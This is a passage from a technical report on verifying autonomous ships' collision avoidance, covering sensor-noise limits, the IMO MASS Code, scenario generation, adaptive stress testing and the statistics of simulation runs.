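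The team simulated a head-on meeting and a crossing in open, calm water, with 1,000 runs at each noise level. They recorded the DCPA, which here means the actual rather than predicted distance between the two ships at their closest point. They also counted course changes of more than 10° as a rough check on whether manoeuvres were few and obvious, as Rule 8 requires.

| Result | Head-on | Crossing |
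|---|---|---|
| Mean DCPA without noise | 374 m | 358 m |
| Mean DCPA with noise | About 365 m above σ = 15 m | About 330 m from σ = 8 m |
| Course changes over 10° without noise | About 3 | About 7 |
| Course changes with noise | More above σ = 9 m | More, with a stronger response |

Noise reduced the mean DCPA by about 8% in the crossing but only 2% in the head-on meeting. Lower noise levels also affected the crossing, while the head-on result hardly changed below σ = 5 m. In both cases, the results varied more from run to run as the noise increased.

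Seven course changes in the noise-free crossing are too many, since one turn away from the target and one turn back should be enough. Løvoll and colleagues suspect a weakness in the control algorithm. If a requirement allowed at most four course changes, this controller would fail it even with perfect sensors, so improving radar accuracy would not help. It therefore makes sense to run the noise-free case first and set an accuracy limit only if the ship passes.

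Both measures are crude. The team calls its 10° threshold somewhat arbitrary, and DCPA does not distinguish between own ship crossing 330 m ahead of the target and passing 330 m astern.

### A worked limit on noise

Suppose own ship must stay at least 250 m from the target in 99% of crossings. If the DCPA at a given noise level is roughly Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation s, the requirement is

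m − z·s ≥ 250 m,

where z is 2.33 for a permitted failure share of 1%.

In the published crossing results, m is about 330 m from σ = 8 m. The value of s used here, three times σ, is an assumption rather than a result of the study. It is about the error in a target's predicted position if the ship tracks the target for one minute, with a detection every 2.5 seconds, and then projects its motion 265 seconds ahead, as in the earlier crossing example. The real spread could be smaller because the controller receives better information as the ships get closer.

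| σ | Mean DCPA | Assumed standard deviation of DCPA | Share of runs below 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 330 m | 24 m | 0.04% |
| 12 m | 330 m | 36 m | 1.3% |
| 16 m | 330 m | 48 m | 4.8% |
| 20 m | 330 m | 60 m | 9.1% |

The largest acceptable σ is 80/(2.33 × 3), or about 11 m.

The mean DCPA is a poor basis for the limit because it stays at 330 m in every row, while the share of failures grows about 200-fold. A designer who required only a mean of 250 m would accept all four noise levels. The mean also barely changes when mistakes are rare. If own ship misjudged 2% of its encounters and passed at 100 m in those cases, the mean would fall by less than 5 m, but the share of failures would be at least twice the permitted 1%.

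Changing one assumption at a time shows which inputs matter most:

| Change | Largest acceptable σ |
|---|---|
| None | 11 m |
| Permitted failure share of 0.1% instead of 1% | 9 m |
| Minimum distance of 300 m instead of 250 m | 5–6 m |
| DCPA spread of 2σ instead of 3σ | 17 m |
| DCPA spread of 4σ instead of 3σ | 9 m |
| Controller passes 50 m further away on average | 19 m |

(The 300 m case also assumes that the mean falls in a straight line from 358 m without noise to 330 m at σ = 8 m.)

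Cutting the permitted share of failures to a tenth lowers the limit on perception error by only about a quarter. This is reassuring, given how uncertain the share is, but it depends on the Gaussian assumption. With a heavier tail, the same change could require a much lower limit. Designers should therefore count the failures in the simulated runs directly and use a fitted curve only as a check.

Showing that failures are rare takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that the true share of failed runs is below 1%, a designer can accept at most four failures in 1,000 runs. This criterion reduces the limit in the example to about 10 m. Even 1,000 runs without a failure only show that the share is below about 0.3%, so a requirement of 0.1% needs around 3,000 runs without a failure.

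### What the limit applies to

Løvoll and colleagues demonstrate a method and do not set a numerical limit for any ship. A limit derived this way applies only to one combination of controller, tracker, hull and set of encounters. The same calculation gives a limit of about 16 m for the head-on meeting, so a ship that faces both encounters would have to meet the stricter limit from the crossing. Overtaking or an encounter with three vessels could require an even stricter limit.

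The controller's settings matter as much as the sensor. In the example, passing 50 m further away allows σ to rise from 11 to 19 m, but it lengthens detours and leaves fewer permitted courses in crowded water. Løvoll and colleagues also note that a controller that updates its plan more often reacts more to changes in the detections. A software update that changes how often the controller replans could therefore make an approved radar inadequate, even if the radar's accuracy stays the same.

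A value of σ is also incomplete without the update rate, which affects how much noise the tracker can average out. The published results cover only random noise. A full specification would also need limits on bias, delay, missed detections and false tracks. The designer would have to test these together, because a ship that copes with each one alone might not cope with all of them at once.

Real radar errors are much larger than those in the simulation. Keeping the sideways error to 11 m at a distance of 3,000 m would require a bearing error of about 0.2°, but the IMO's radar standard allows 1°. The radar positions off Zhoushan had a root-mean-square error of 215 m, nearly 20 times the 11 m limit, though part of that error may have been constant or slow to change.

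Radar can still be useful for autonomous ships. A constant bearing error causes a smaller position error at short range, so a simulation that applies the same σ at every distance can overstate the error nearby or understate it far away. Specifying separate errors for bearing and distance, and calculating the position error from them at each moment, would be more realistic. Løvoll and colleagues acknowledge that their noise does not come from measurements of real sensors or trackers, and they plan to add more realistic sensors and trackers.

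### What the IMO code asks for

In May 2026, the IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* as resolution MSC.595(111), effective 1 July 2026. The code is voluntary, and its provisions use "should". According to the U.S. Coast Guard, it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The resolution invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The code applies even to single autonomous functions on a ship that still has a crew, but it does not cover passenger ships such as the Olympia Dream Seto.

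| Subject | What the code asks for | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Analyse random faults, design errors and unexpected interactions between systems, then verify that the safeguards work | The method and the level of acceptable risk |
| Navigation | Follow the COLREGs, maintain "adequate" situational awareness, and avoid collisions in good time without creating another intolerable risk | How accurate the tracks must be |
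| Operating limits | Define the conditions in which the ship and each autonomous system can work safely | The values of the limits |
| Fallback | Enter a predefined state if the ship leaves its operating limits, with a response that can be tested | The conditions that trigger it |

The code is goal-based, so it specifies what a ship must achieve but not the technical solution. For example, it calls for systems that are robust in adverse conditions but gives no measure of robustness. Its template for describing a ship's limits includes suggested wording such as "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", and the applicant has to fill in the number.

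A noise limit would fit into this framework at several points. By the end of preliminary design, the design should be clear enough to set testable performance criteria. The test plan should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their timing. Simulation can be part of the evidence but should not replace full-scale tests.

Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within its design limits, and the ship should raise an alert if a critical system is about to exceed them. A noise limit is therefore useful in service only if the ship can estimate the current sensor noise. Comparing new detections with the tracker's predictions gives some indication of it. A substitute such as visibility or rainfall may be easier to monitor, but the designer would then have to show how it relates to sensor error.

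Under the code, major software updates can also require an additional survey, and the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment if changes to the original assumptions alter how the ship operates. Owners should also recalculate the noise limit for each new version of the avoidance software.

In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot, who co-chairs the marine engineering institute's group on autonomous ships, supports the goal-based approach but warns that much work remains to get from a requirement to proof that a system meets it. He considers fallback possibly the most complex part of the code. The difficult questions include which environmental values mark the boundary, how a ship recognises that it is getting close, and what evidence shows that the fallback is safe.

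### The draft, the final text and the timetable

Some commentary on the code refers to a draft, MSC 111/5/3, rather than the adopted text. According to the IMO's report of the session, the working group used this draft as its base document and also considered proposed changes. These included a set of mostly small editorial amendments proposed by three states and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026).

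The numbering also changed between drafts and the final code. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) cites the draft's Articles 4.7 for connectivity and 13.2 for minimum crewing. These are Articles 4.5 and 14.2 in the final code. Safety of navigation was chapter 17 in an earlier draft that IACS (2026) describes and is now chapter 16.

Friedman argues that the draft's demand for human oversight is in tension with its definition of autonomy. The adopted text keeps this tension. It defines autonomous systems as able to determine actions without human intervention under specified conditions, but also calls for crew or remote operators to be ready to take over at all times. Designers of perception systems therefore cannot assume that no human is available, but they should not rely on one to intervene at the last second either.

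IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) sets out the path to a mandatory code:

- **December 2026:** work on a framework for an experience-building phase, in which users of the voluntary code report how it works in practice.
- **2028:** development of the mandatory code, and consideration of the amendments to SOLAS that would make it binding.
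- **By 1 July 2030:** adoption.
- **1 January 2032:** entry into force.

This schedule may slip. Several delegations called it unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force, and the working group ran out of time to discuss the framework in May. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. If it does, it could adopt binding text before there is enough operating data to support numerical limits.

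### Radar standards and classification rules

The accuracy requirements that existing radar standards set for manufacturers are meant for radars used by a human officer rather than an autonomous system. The officer can also look out of the window and usually leaves a generous margin.

| Source of requirements | What it covers | Numerical accuracy for autonomous perception |
|---|---|---|
| IMO code for autonomous ships | The ship and its autonomous functions | None |
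| IMO radar standards | Radar and its target tracking | None for the whole perception system, only for the radar |
| Classification societies | Technical rules and approval, which differ between societies | No explicit criteria, judging by DNV researchers' account in 2025 |

In the worked example, a σ of 11 m corresponds to a DCPA error of about 65 m with 95% probability. The radar standards allow 556 m after three minutes of steady tracking, almost nine times as much.

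The factor of nine depends on an assumed spread and a chosen minimum distance of 250 m, so it does not by itself justify making the standard nine times stricter. A ship that always stays a nautical mile away in open water could tolerate much larger errors.

Classification societies are well placed to set accuracy requirements for autonomous perception, because they already approve ships' equipment and governments can authorise them to issue certificates under the code. However, Løvoll and colleagues wrote in 2025 of a "current lack of explicit assurance criteria". Three of them work for a classification society, so their statement is fairly good evidence that no generally accepted accuracy limit existed then, although a society may have agreed limits for individual projects.

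A single limit for all ships would be a mistake, for the same reasons the worked example applies to only one design. A common procedure would be more useful. Classification societies could agree on a set of encounters, the types of error to add, the number of runs and how to count failures, then let each designer derive the limits. IMarEST similarly argues for a shared, vendor-neutral interpretation of the code, because the sector could fragment if every supplier, regulator and classification society develops its own.

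### As safe as a conventional ship

The code aims for the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", but in its first announcement the IMO (2026) wrote of "equivalent" standards. The two phrases could lead to different targets. People expect more safety from a ship that follows the rules than ships achieve on average, because the average includes crews who were tired, distracted or sailing too fast. The code does not specify which level it requires.

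Several baselines are possible:

| Baseline | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate of existing ships | Measures actual harm | Collisions are rare, and rates vary by ship type and area |
| Compliance with existing rules | Fits current approval practice | The rules give few numbers for lookout or passing distance |
| Performance of human officers in the same encounters | Can be tested in a simulator | Depends on which officers take part, and they may behave differently at sea |

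Collision rates are the most obvious basis for a requirement, but they take too long to test. If conventional ships of a certain type have one serious collision per 500 ship-years, showing with 95% confidence that autonomous ships are no worse would take about 1,500 ship-years without a collision, or 375 years for the four Japanese ships. The software would change many times during that period.

Comparing the ship with human officers seems the most practical way to set a noise limit. Officers could handle the same simulated crossings, and the distance they keep in 99% of runs could replace the arbitrary 250 m. They should have realistic radar data and visibility, so that the baseline for fog reflects what people can do in fog. Matching an average officer may still be too low a standard, because a flaw in widely used software can affect every ship that runs it, while officers' mistakes are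 more varied.

An overall average can also hide a shift in who bears the risk. An uncrewed cargo ship has no one aboard to be injured, so total casualties could fall even if it hit more small boats. Under the code, autonomous ships have no privilege over conventional ones, and all ships should be able to coexist without negatively affecting one another. This supports separate targets for harm to other vessels and to the boats that are hardest to detect.

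For now, the baseline is largely set by each applicant and the flag state, the country that registers the ship. They agree on the evaluation criteria and a plan for assessing them, so two countries could approve the same ship against different standards. If the ship changes flag, its certificate lapses, and the new country has to satisfy itself that the ship complies. Countries whose waters the ship enters also have a say, because the resolution only urges governments to facilitate its operation if they are satisfied that it complies, together with any additional measures needed for safety in their jurisdiction.

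## Testing in simulation and at sea

A test plan for an autonomous ship has to specify which encounters the ship will face and what counts as a pass. Nobody can test every encounter. If 18 quantities describe an encounter and each can take ten values, there are 10¹⁸ combinations, and a computer simulating a million per second would need more than 30,000 years to run them all.

### From 10,000 encounters to 62

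In *Ships traffic encounter scenarios generation using sampling and clustering techniques*, Bolbot, Gkerekos and Theotokatos (2021) proposed a way to reduce the number of encounter scenarios to test. In their example, a 75-metre cargo ship off the Norwegian coast meets a 12-metre high-speed craft and a six-metre sailing boat. Neither boat has to carry AIS, so recorded traffic might not include them. Eighteen quantities define the encounter: the positions, speeds and courses of the three vessels, and the strength and direction of the current, waves and wind.

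The 2021 paper starts from 10,000 encounters but does not state how many remain after each step. Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing*, give the numbers for a revised version:

| Step | What happens | Encounters left |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A Sobol sequence, which fills the range of values more evenly than random draws, sets the 18 quantities | 10,000 |
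| Hazard criteria | Fixed rules remove the safe encounters | 1,810 |
| Risk classes | Each encounter gets six risk values | 1,810 |
| Clustering | An algorithm groups encounters with similar risk values | 1,810, in 62 groups |
| Selection | The riskiest encounter represents each group | 62 |

In the 2021 version, an encounter is hazardous if the closest point of approach is less than 10 minutes ahead, the DCPA is smaller than the radius of own ship's safety domain, and the target is within one nautical mile. The last condition is questionable because it would discard the crossing example, which starts at 2,828 m, even though the ships would pass 188 m apart in under five minutes. The rules also use exact data, so they remove encounters that are safe in reality but look dangerous in noisy radar data. Bolbot and colleagues acknowledge that safe encounters are worth testing if a system overreacts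 to them, but leave that case out.

Three of the six risk values describe how close and how soon own ship will meet each boat and the shore. The others measure how many speeds and courses the other boats rule out, how far own ship must change its velocity to escape, and how bad the weather is. The weather value is the product of wave height, current and wind, so it is zero when there is no current, even in a gale. The team lists visibility as a relevant factor but does not include it in the 18 quantities, so none of the 62 encounters takes place in fog.

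The last step is the most doubtful because it assumes that a system that passes the riskiest encounter in a group will also pass the rest. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, warn that small changes in speed, course or position can completely change how an automated system behaves. A planner may handle a very close crossing with a clear starboard turn, yet be slow to choose a direction in a milder one where port and starboard score almost the same.

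Adding samples reduces the differences between neighbouring encounters only slowly. With 10,000 samples, they differ by about 18% of the range of each quantity. Ten million samples would reduce this only to 12%, which is 43° for a ship's course. The number of groups has not clearly settled either. It was 79 with 2,000 samples, 97 with 5,000 and 62 with 10,000.

### Benchmarks, samples, recordings and searches

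Sampling is one of four common sources of test encounters.

| Source | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Comparing systems, and retesting one after an update | Developers can tune software to the known cases |
| Random sampling | Estimating a failure rate, if the samples match real traffic | Most runs are easy: 82% of Bolbot and colleagues' samples were safe |
| Recorded traffic | Realistic routes, speeds and frequencies | Few boats without AIS, and no events that have yet to happen |
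| Failure search | Finding weaknesses quickly | The share of failures it finds is not a failure rate |

Lee, Namgung and Kim (2025) build test encounters from actual collisions, because they consider invented tracks and simplified encounters a poor match for real conditions. But a recorded track is not exactly the path the ship followed, because AIS positions contain errors. The other vessel was also responding to a ship with a human crew, and its replayed track won't change if the autonomous ship turns earlier than that crew did.

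The best-known older benchmark is a set of 22 situations that Imazu proposed in 1987. Pedersen and colleagues at DNV object that its speeds and positions are fixed and that all the ships would collide at the same point at the same moment, which is unlikely in real traffic. They propose 55 standard situations instead, built from five types of encounter: head-on, crossing as the give-way vessel, crossing as the stand-on vessel, overtaking, and being overtaken. Five of the situations have one target ship, 15 have two, and 35 have three.

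Each target is on course to hit own ship, but at a different time. In one case, a crossing vessel would hit after 10 minutes and a head-on vessel after 20. The set is meant for quick screening, and software that fails any case needs an update before another round of testing. DNV also provides a free program that generates variations.

The 55 situations specify bearings, speeds and times, but not sensor error. Some targets start up to 14 nautical miles away, and a simulator that reports them from the start gives the software more warning than a typical ship's radar would. Testers who want to include the effects of imperfect perception therefore have to add detection ranges and noise.

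### The 2026 campaign at MARIN

Robosys, a supplier of navigation software, says its VOYAGER AI program was tested on the 55 DNV situations in a simulator at MARIN, the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MarineLink, *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software*, 2026). The company also lists fishing vessels, navigation near shore, dense traffic derived from AIS data, and random and expert-designed encounters. According to the announcement, MARIN scored the program's decisions on safety, predictability and rule compliance, but the announcement doesn't give the scores. Its headline describes the software as validated, while its text says the testbed will be able to validate systems "once mature".

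MARIN's own account, *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026), is more modest. Published five months earlier, it describes an 18-month project for the defence agencies of Singapore and the Netherlands that produced a proof of concept. The project scored two collision avoidance systems on safety, COLREGs compliance and operational performance, and examined whether the scores were specific and explainable enough. MARIN does not name the systems, publish their scores or mention the 55 situations. A follow-up project is meant to turn the testbed into a framework for certification bodies.

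Neither account mentions sensor noise. The campaign therefore provides no public evidence that the software can cope with it.

Workboat365 reports that in 2020 MARIN and Robosys agreed to use an earlier Robosys system as the benchmark in MARIN's testing of autonomous navigation. This raises a question about the test's independence, although it does not show that the test favours Robosys. That question is a good reason to publish the scores alongside those of other suppliers. A common file format would make the results easier to check, and DNV's *maritime schema* is a free one that covers both encounters and results.

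### Searching for failures

A search for failures uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. *Scenario-based Testing of a Ship Collision Avoidance System* describes a neural network that learns during testing which encounters are challenging, so that they make up most of the final test set. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* fits a statistical model to the results and runs new simulations where the model predicts that the ship will only narrowly meet the requirement, or where the prediction is uncertain. Testing stops when the model covers the whole range of cases to a chosen confidence, or when the ship fails to meet the requirement in one of them. That confidence depends on the model, because a smooth curve through two tested cases can miss an abrupt change in the ship's behaviour between them.

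Adaptive stress testing goes further and changes the encounter while it is under way. It comes from aviation, where *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used it to find the most likely near-collisions of a new aircraft collision avoidance system. A reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances instead of the ship. In the ferry study described below, its reward is

- a large bonus if the run ends in a failure,
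- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance by which it missed a failure,
- log p(x) at every other step, where p(x) is the probability of the disturbance x chosen at that step.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the agent looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. For Gaussian noise, an error of k standard deviations lowers the log-probability by k²/2 compared with zero error. One error of three standard deviations lowers it by 4.5, while three errors of one standard deviation lower it by 1.5 in total. The search therefore tends to find failures caused by a run of ordinary errors, and a designer who tests only extreme values could miss these failures.

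Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the method to 100 traffic situations from DNV's generator. The agent steered two target ships by giving each up to five new waypoints, and it caused own ship to collide in 68 of the 100 situations. The collision rate averaged 66.8% over five separate training runs, each of which took about five days on 64 processor cores.

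The result is more informative about the search than about autonomous ships. The collision avoidance system was deliberately simple and could respond to only one target at a time, a weakness that two attackers can exploit. The 100 situations were also the ones the agent had trained on. The agent changed only the targets' routes, so the study does not cover sensor errors.

### A search that also disturbs the sensors

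Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, gave the agent control of both the traffic and the noise. They tested an earlier version of milliAmpere 2's navigation software. milliAmpere 2 is a small passenger ferry that made about 400 public crossings of a canal in Trondheim in 2022. The software follows a fixed route and avoids other vessels only by changing its speed, which can reach 1.2 m/s. It updates its tracks every four seconds.

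Every second, the agent chose each target's speed and heading, and an error to add to the ferry's estimate of its position. Large departures from the target's original course were less probable, so they carried a larger penalty. The errors followed a Gauss–Markov process, in which each error resembles the one before it. A failure occurred when the ferry entered a diamond-shaped zone extending 32.5 m ahead of the target and 22.5 m in the other directions. The zone accounts for the size of both vessels and includes a safety margin, so some failures would have been near misses.

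At first, the agent mostly found ways to ram the ferry while it was stationary, so the team then counted only failures in which the ferry was moving. *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022), an earlier study of a small ferry, had the same difficulty, as the ferry was not at fault in most of the first failures. Its researchers tried four other formulations of the search to get more relevant results.

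With the new definition, the agent caused 4,493 failures in 50,000 runs when it had access to the simulator's state. It caused 4,035 when it could only choose the random seeds, the numbers from which the simulator generates its disturbances. The small difference is useful because a supplier can have its software tested using only the seeds, without revealing how the software works.

How much the noise contributed to the failures is unclear. In one published failure, a westbound target turned south towards the ferry seven seconds before the collision, which left time for only one or two track updates. In another, two vessels trapped the ferry, and one turned sharply after the last update. Both cases point to sudden manoeuvres and slow updates rather than random error. Repeating each failure with the same target movements but no noise would separate the causes, but Vatle and colleagues do not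 report such a test.

A master's thesis, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Situational Awareness for an Autonomous Passenger Ferry* (2022), used a guided search to look for failures in the tracker itself. It found them significantly more often than a random search did. The test ended at the tracker, so it cannot show which failures would have led to a collision. The most informative experiment would combine the two designs, with ordinary traffic and an agent that can disturb only the sensors.

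### From a perfect target list to the open sea

The errors that a test can reveal depend on which parts of the system are real.

| Test | What it can expose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to a perfect target list | How planning and control respond to random error, delay and dropouts | Any error the tester did not think to add |
| Simulated radar echoes, camera images and lidar points | Merged echoes, hidden vessels, false detections and wrong associations | Effects missing from the sensor and weather models |
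| Replayed recordings | Real clutter, glare, blind sectors and detector mistakes | The effect of own ship's manoeuvres on later measurements |
| Hardware in the loop, with real computers and simulated signals | Slow calculations, faulty connections and failed switches to a backup | Real sensor physics |
| Real ship, simulated traffic | Real steering, wind, waves and delays in control | Real detection of the targets |
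| Sea trial | Interactions among all of these | Rare events and dangerous encounters |

The DNV noise study used a target list, the cheapest type of test, because it had to repeat the same encounter 1,000 times at each noise level. Such a test isolates the planner, but it can make the planner seem safer than it is if the developer adds only Gaussian noise.

Recorded sensor data contains real errors, including ones nobody predicted, but it cannot fully test avoidance because it was measured from the path the ship actually took. Once the software chooses a different turn, the recorded images and echoes no longer match where the ship would be. Replay is therefore best for testing detectors and trackers, especially if the target vessels carried GPS loggers.

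Hardware tests matter because a correct program can still respond too late on the ship's own computer. *Integration Test Procedures for a Collision Avoidance Decision Support System Using STPA* (Dugan and Skjetne, 2023) explains that DNV's guidelines require tests of both failure responses and integrated functions. The failure-response tests normally come from a failure analysis, but the methods for designing integration tests are ambiguous.

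In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel place a real vessel in simulated traffic so that it can attempt near-collisions without endangering anyone. But simulated ships return no radar echo, so the tester still has to invent the sensor errors. Testing with real target ships produces real sensor errors but requires wider safety margins. For its 2019 North Sea trials, MARIN first ran its benchmark encounters on a bridge simulator, as de Jong and van Heel (2019) describe in *First ever autonomous vessel trials held in the North Sea*.

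### Does simulated noise resemble real noise?

There is little evidence on how well simulated sensor errors match real ones. Neither Løvoll and colleagues nor Vatle and colleagues compare the two in the same encounter.

A simulator needs to reproduce how errors persist from scan to scan as well as their size, because averaging reduces persistent errors less. The earlier average of 25 independent readings with σ = 10 m had a standard deviation of 2 m. If the readings are 2.5 seconds apart and the correlation between errors decays exponentially with a time constant of 10 seconds, the standard deviation of the average is about 5.2 m. In that case, a simulator with the correct σ but independent errors would make the tracker look more than twice as accurate as it is.

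The Gauss–Markov noise in the ferry study includes this persistence, so it is in principle more realistic than independent noise, but its time constant still has to be estimated from measurements. A good way to check the noise model would be to record a sensor's output on a real ship, with GPS loggers on the target vessels, and then simulate the same encounters. The simulated and measured errors should have similar spread, persistence, largest values and growth with distance, and the sensor should miss vessels about as often in simulation as at sea.

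### What clean runs prove

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
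| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

A short sea trial can prove little about rare failures. The 2017 Trondheimsfjord trials described earlier, for example, numbered only seven. To show a failure rate below one in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 runs if none fail, or about 474,000 if one does.

Simulation is the only practical way to test a system in 300,000 encounters. At 20 minutes each, they would take more than 11 years to simulate one after another in real time, but many computers running faster than real time could finish them in days. A ship at sea that met ten vessels a day would need 82 years.

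The calculation holds only for independent runs drawn from the traffic the ship will meet. Running each of the 55 DNV situations 1,000 times gives 55,000 results from only 55 arrangements of ships. Passing all 55 once does not even establish the 5.3% in the table, because experts chose the situations rather than drawing them at random. Reusing the same random errors, as in the tests of agents A and B, makes noise levels easier to compare but adds no independent evidence.

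Failure searches are even less like real traffic. The ferry's 8–9% failure rate comes from runs in which an opponent was trying to cause failures. A tester can in principle convert it to a rate for real traffic by weighting each run. If the search makes a certain turn 1,000 times as common as in real traffic, each failure with that turn counts as a thousandth of a failure. This requires a reliable estimate of how often real vessels make such turns.

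More simulation runs make the estimated collision rate more precise, but they cannot correct a wrong noise model. Suppose the radar completely misses a small boat in one encounter in 1,000, and half of these encounters end in a collision. The true rate is then at least 50 collisions per 100,000 encounters. If the simulated radar detects every boat, 300,000 runs without a collision would suggest a rate below one in 100,000, and three million would suggest a rate below one in a million.

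After the first few thousand runs, improving the model is therefore often more useful than adding runs. Developers can record real sensor errors, add missed detections and wrong associations, and look for encounters that the generator cannot produce. Large numbers of runs become worthwhile once the simulator includes those errors.

### Scoring compliance with the rules

A vessel can avoid a collision and still break the COLREGs, so testers also need to measure rule compliance. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues propose a "road test" of compliance before autonomous vessels operate near people. They provide tools that evaluate compliance during an encounter and afterwards.

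Any such score has to put numbers on vague terms such as "readily apparent". Suppose one evaluator's marks rise linearly from zero for a turn of 10° or less to full marks for a turn of 30° or more. A 20° turn then gets half marks, but an evaluator who considers 20° readily apparent would give it full marks.

Small differences in definition can change whether a manoeuvre is scored as compliant. DNV's default treats courses as nearly reciprocal if they are within 5° of exactly opposite, while many developers use 6°. If a target approaches slightly from port, 5.5° off the reciprocal course, the 6° limit makes the encounter a head-on meeting in which own ship must turn to starboard, while the 5° limit makes it a crossing in which own ship should at first hold its course. Under Rule 14, a ship in doubt must assume a head-on meeting. This favours the wider limit, but an automatic score will reflect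 it only if the designer builds it in.

Measures of risk are not settled either. Bolbot and colleagues complained in 2021 that there was no common standard for risk measures or safety domains, and they changed their own formula a year later. With a limit of 10 minutes, the crossing example's TCPA of 265 seconds gives an urgency of 0.56 under the 2021 formula and 0.44 under the 2022 one. These values fall on opposite sides of a pass mark of 0.5, though neither is wrong.

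Some safe behaviour also does not fit the rules well. The Trondheim ferry avoids vessels by slowing down, and Vatle and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully match the COLREGs, which rely more on changes of course. A score that rewards large turns would penalise a ferry for stopping safely in a narrow canal.

MARIN scores safety, compliance and performance separately. This is better than using a single total, which can hide a rare collision, as a mean passing distance can. Any collision should count as a failed test, whatever the other scores.

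With sensor noise, the evaluator must also choose whether to judge a manoeuvre against the target's true motion or the track that the software received. Suppose the radar shows a crossing vessel as head-on, and own ship turns to starboard as the head-on rule requires. The planner acted correctly given the track, but under the true motion the ship may have breached its duty to hold course. Approval should depend on the true motion, since that is what the other crew sees. The track-based score is still worth recording, because a large gap between the two scores indicates a fault in perception rather than in the planner.
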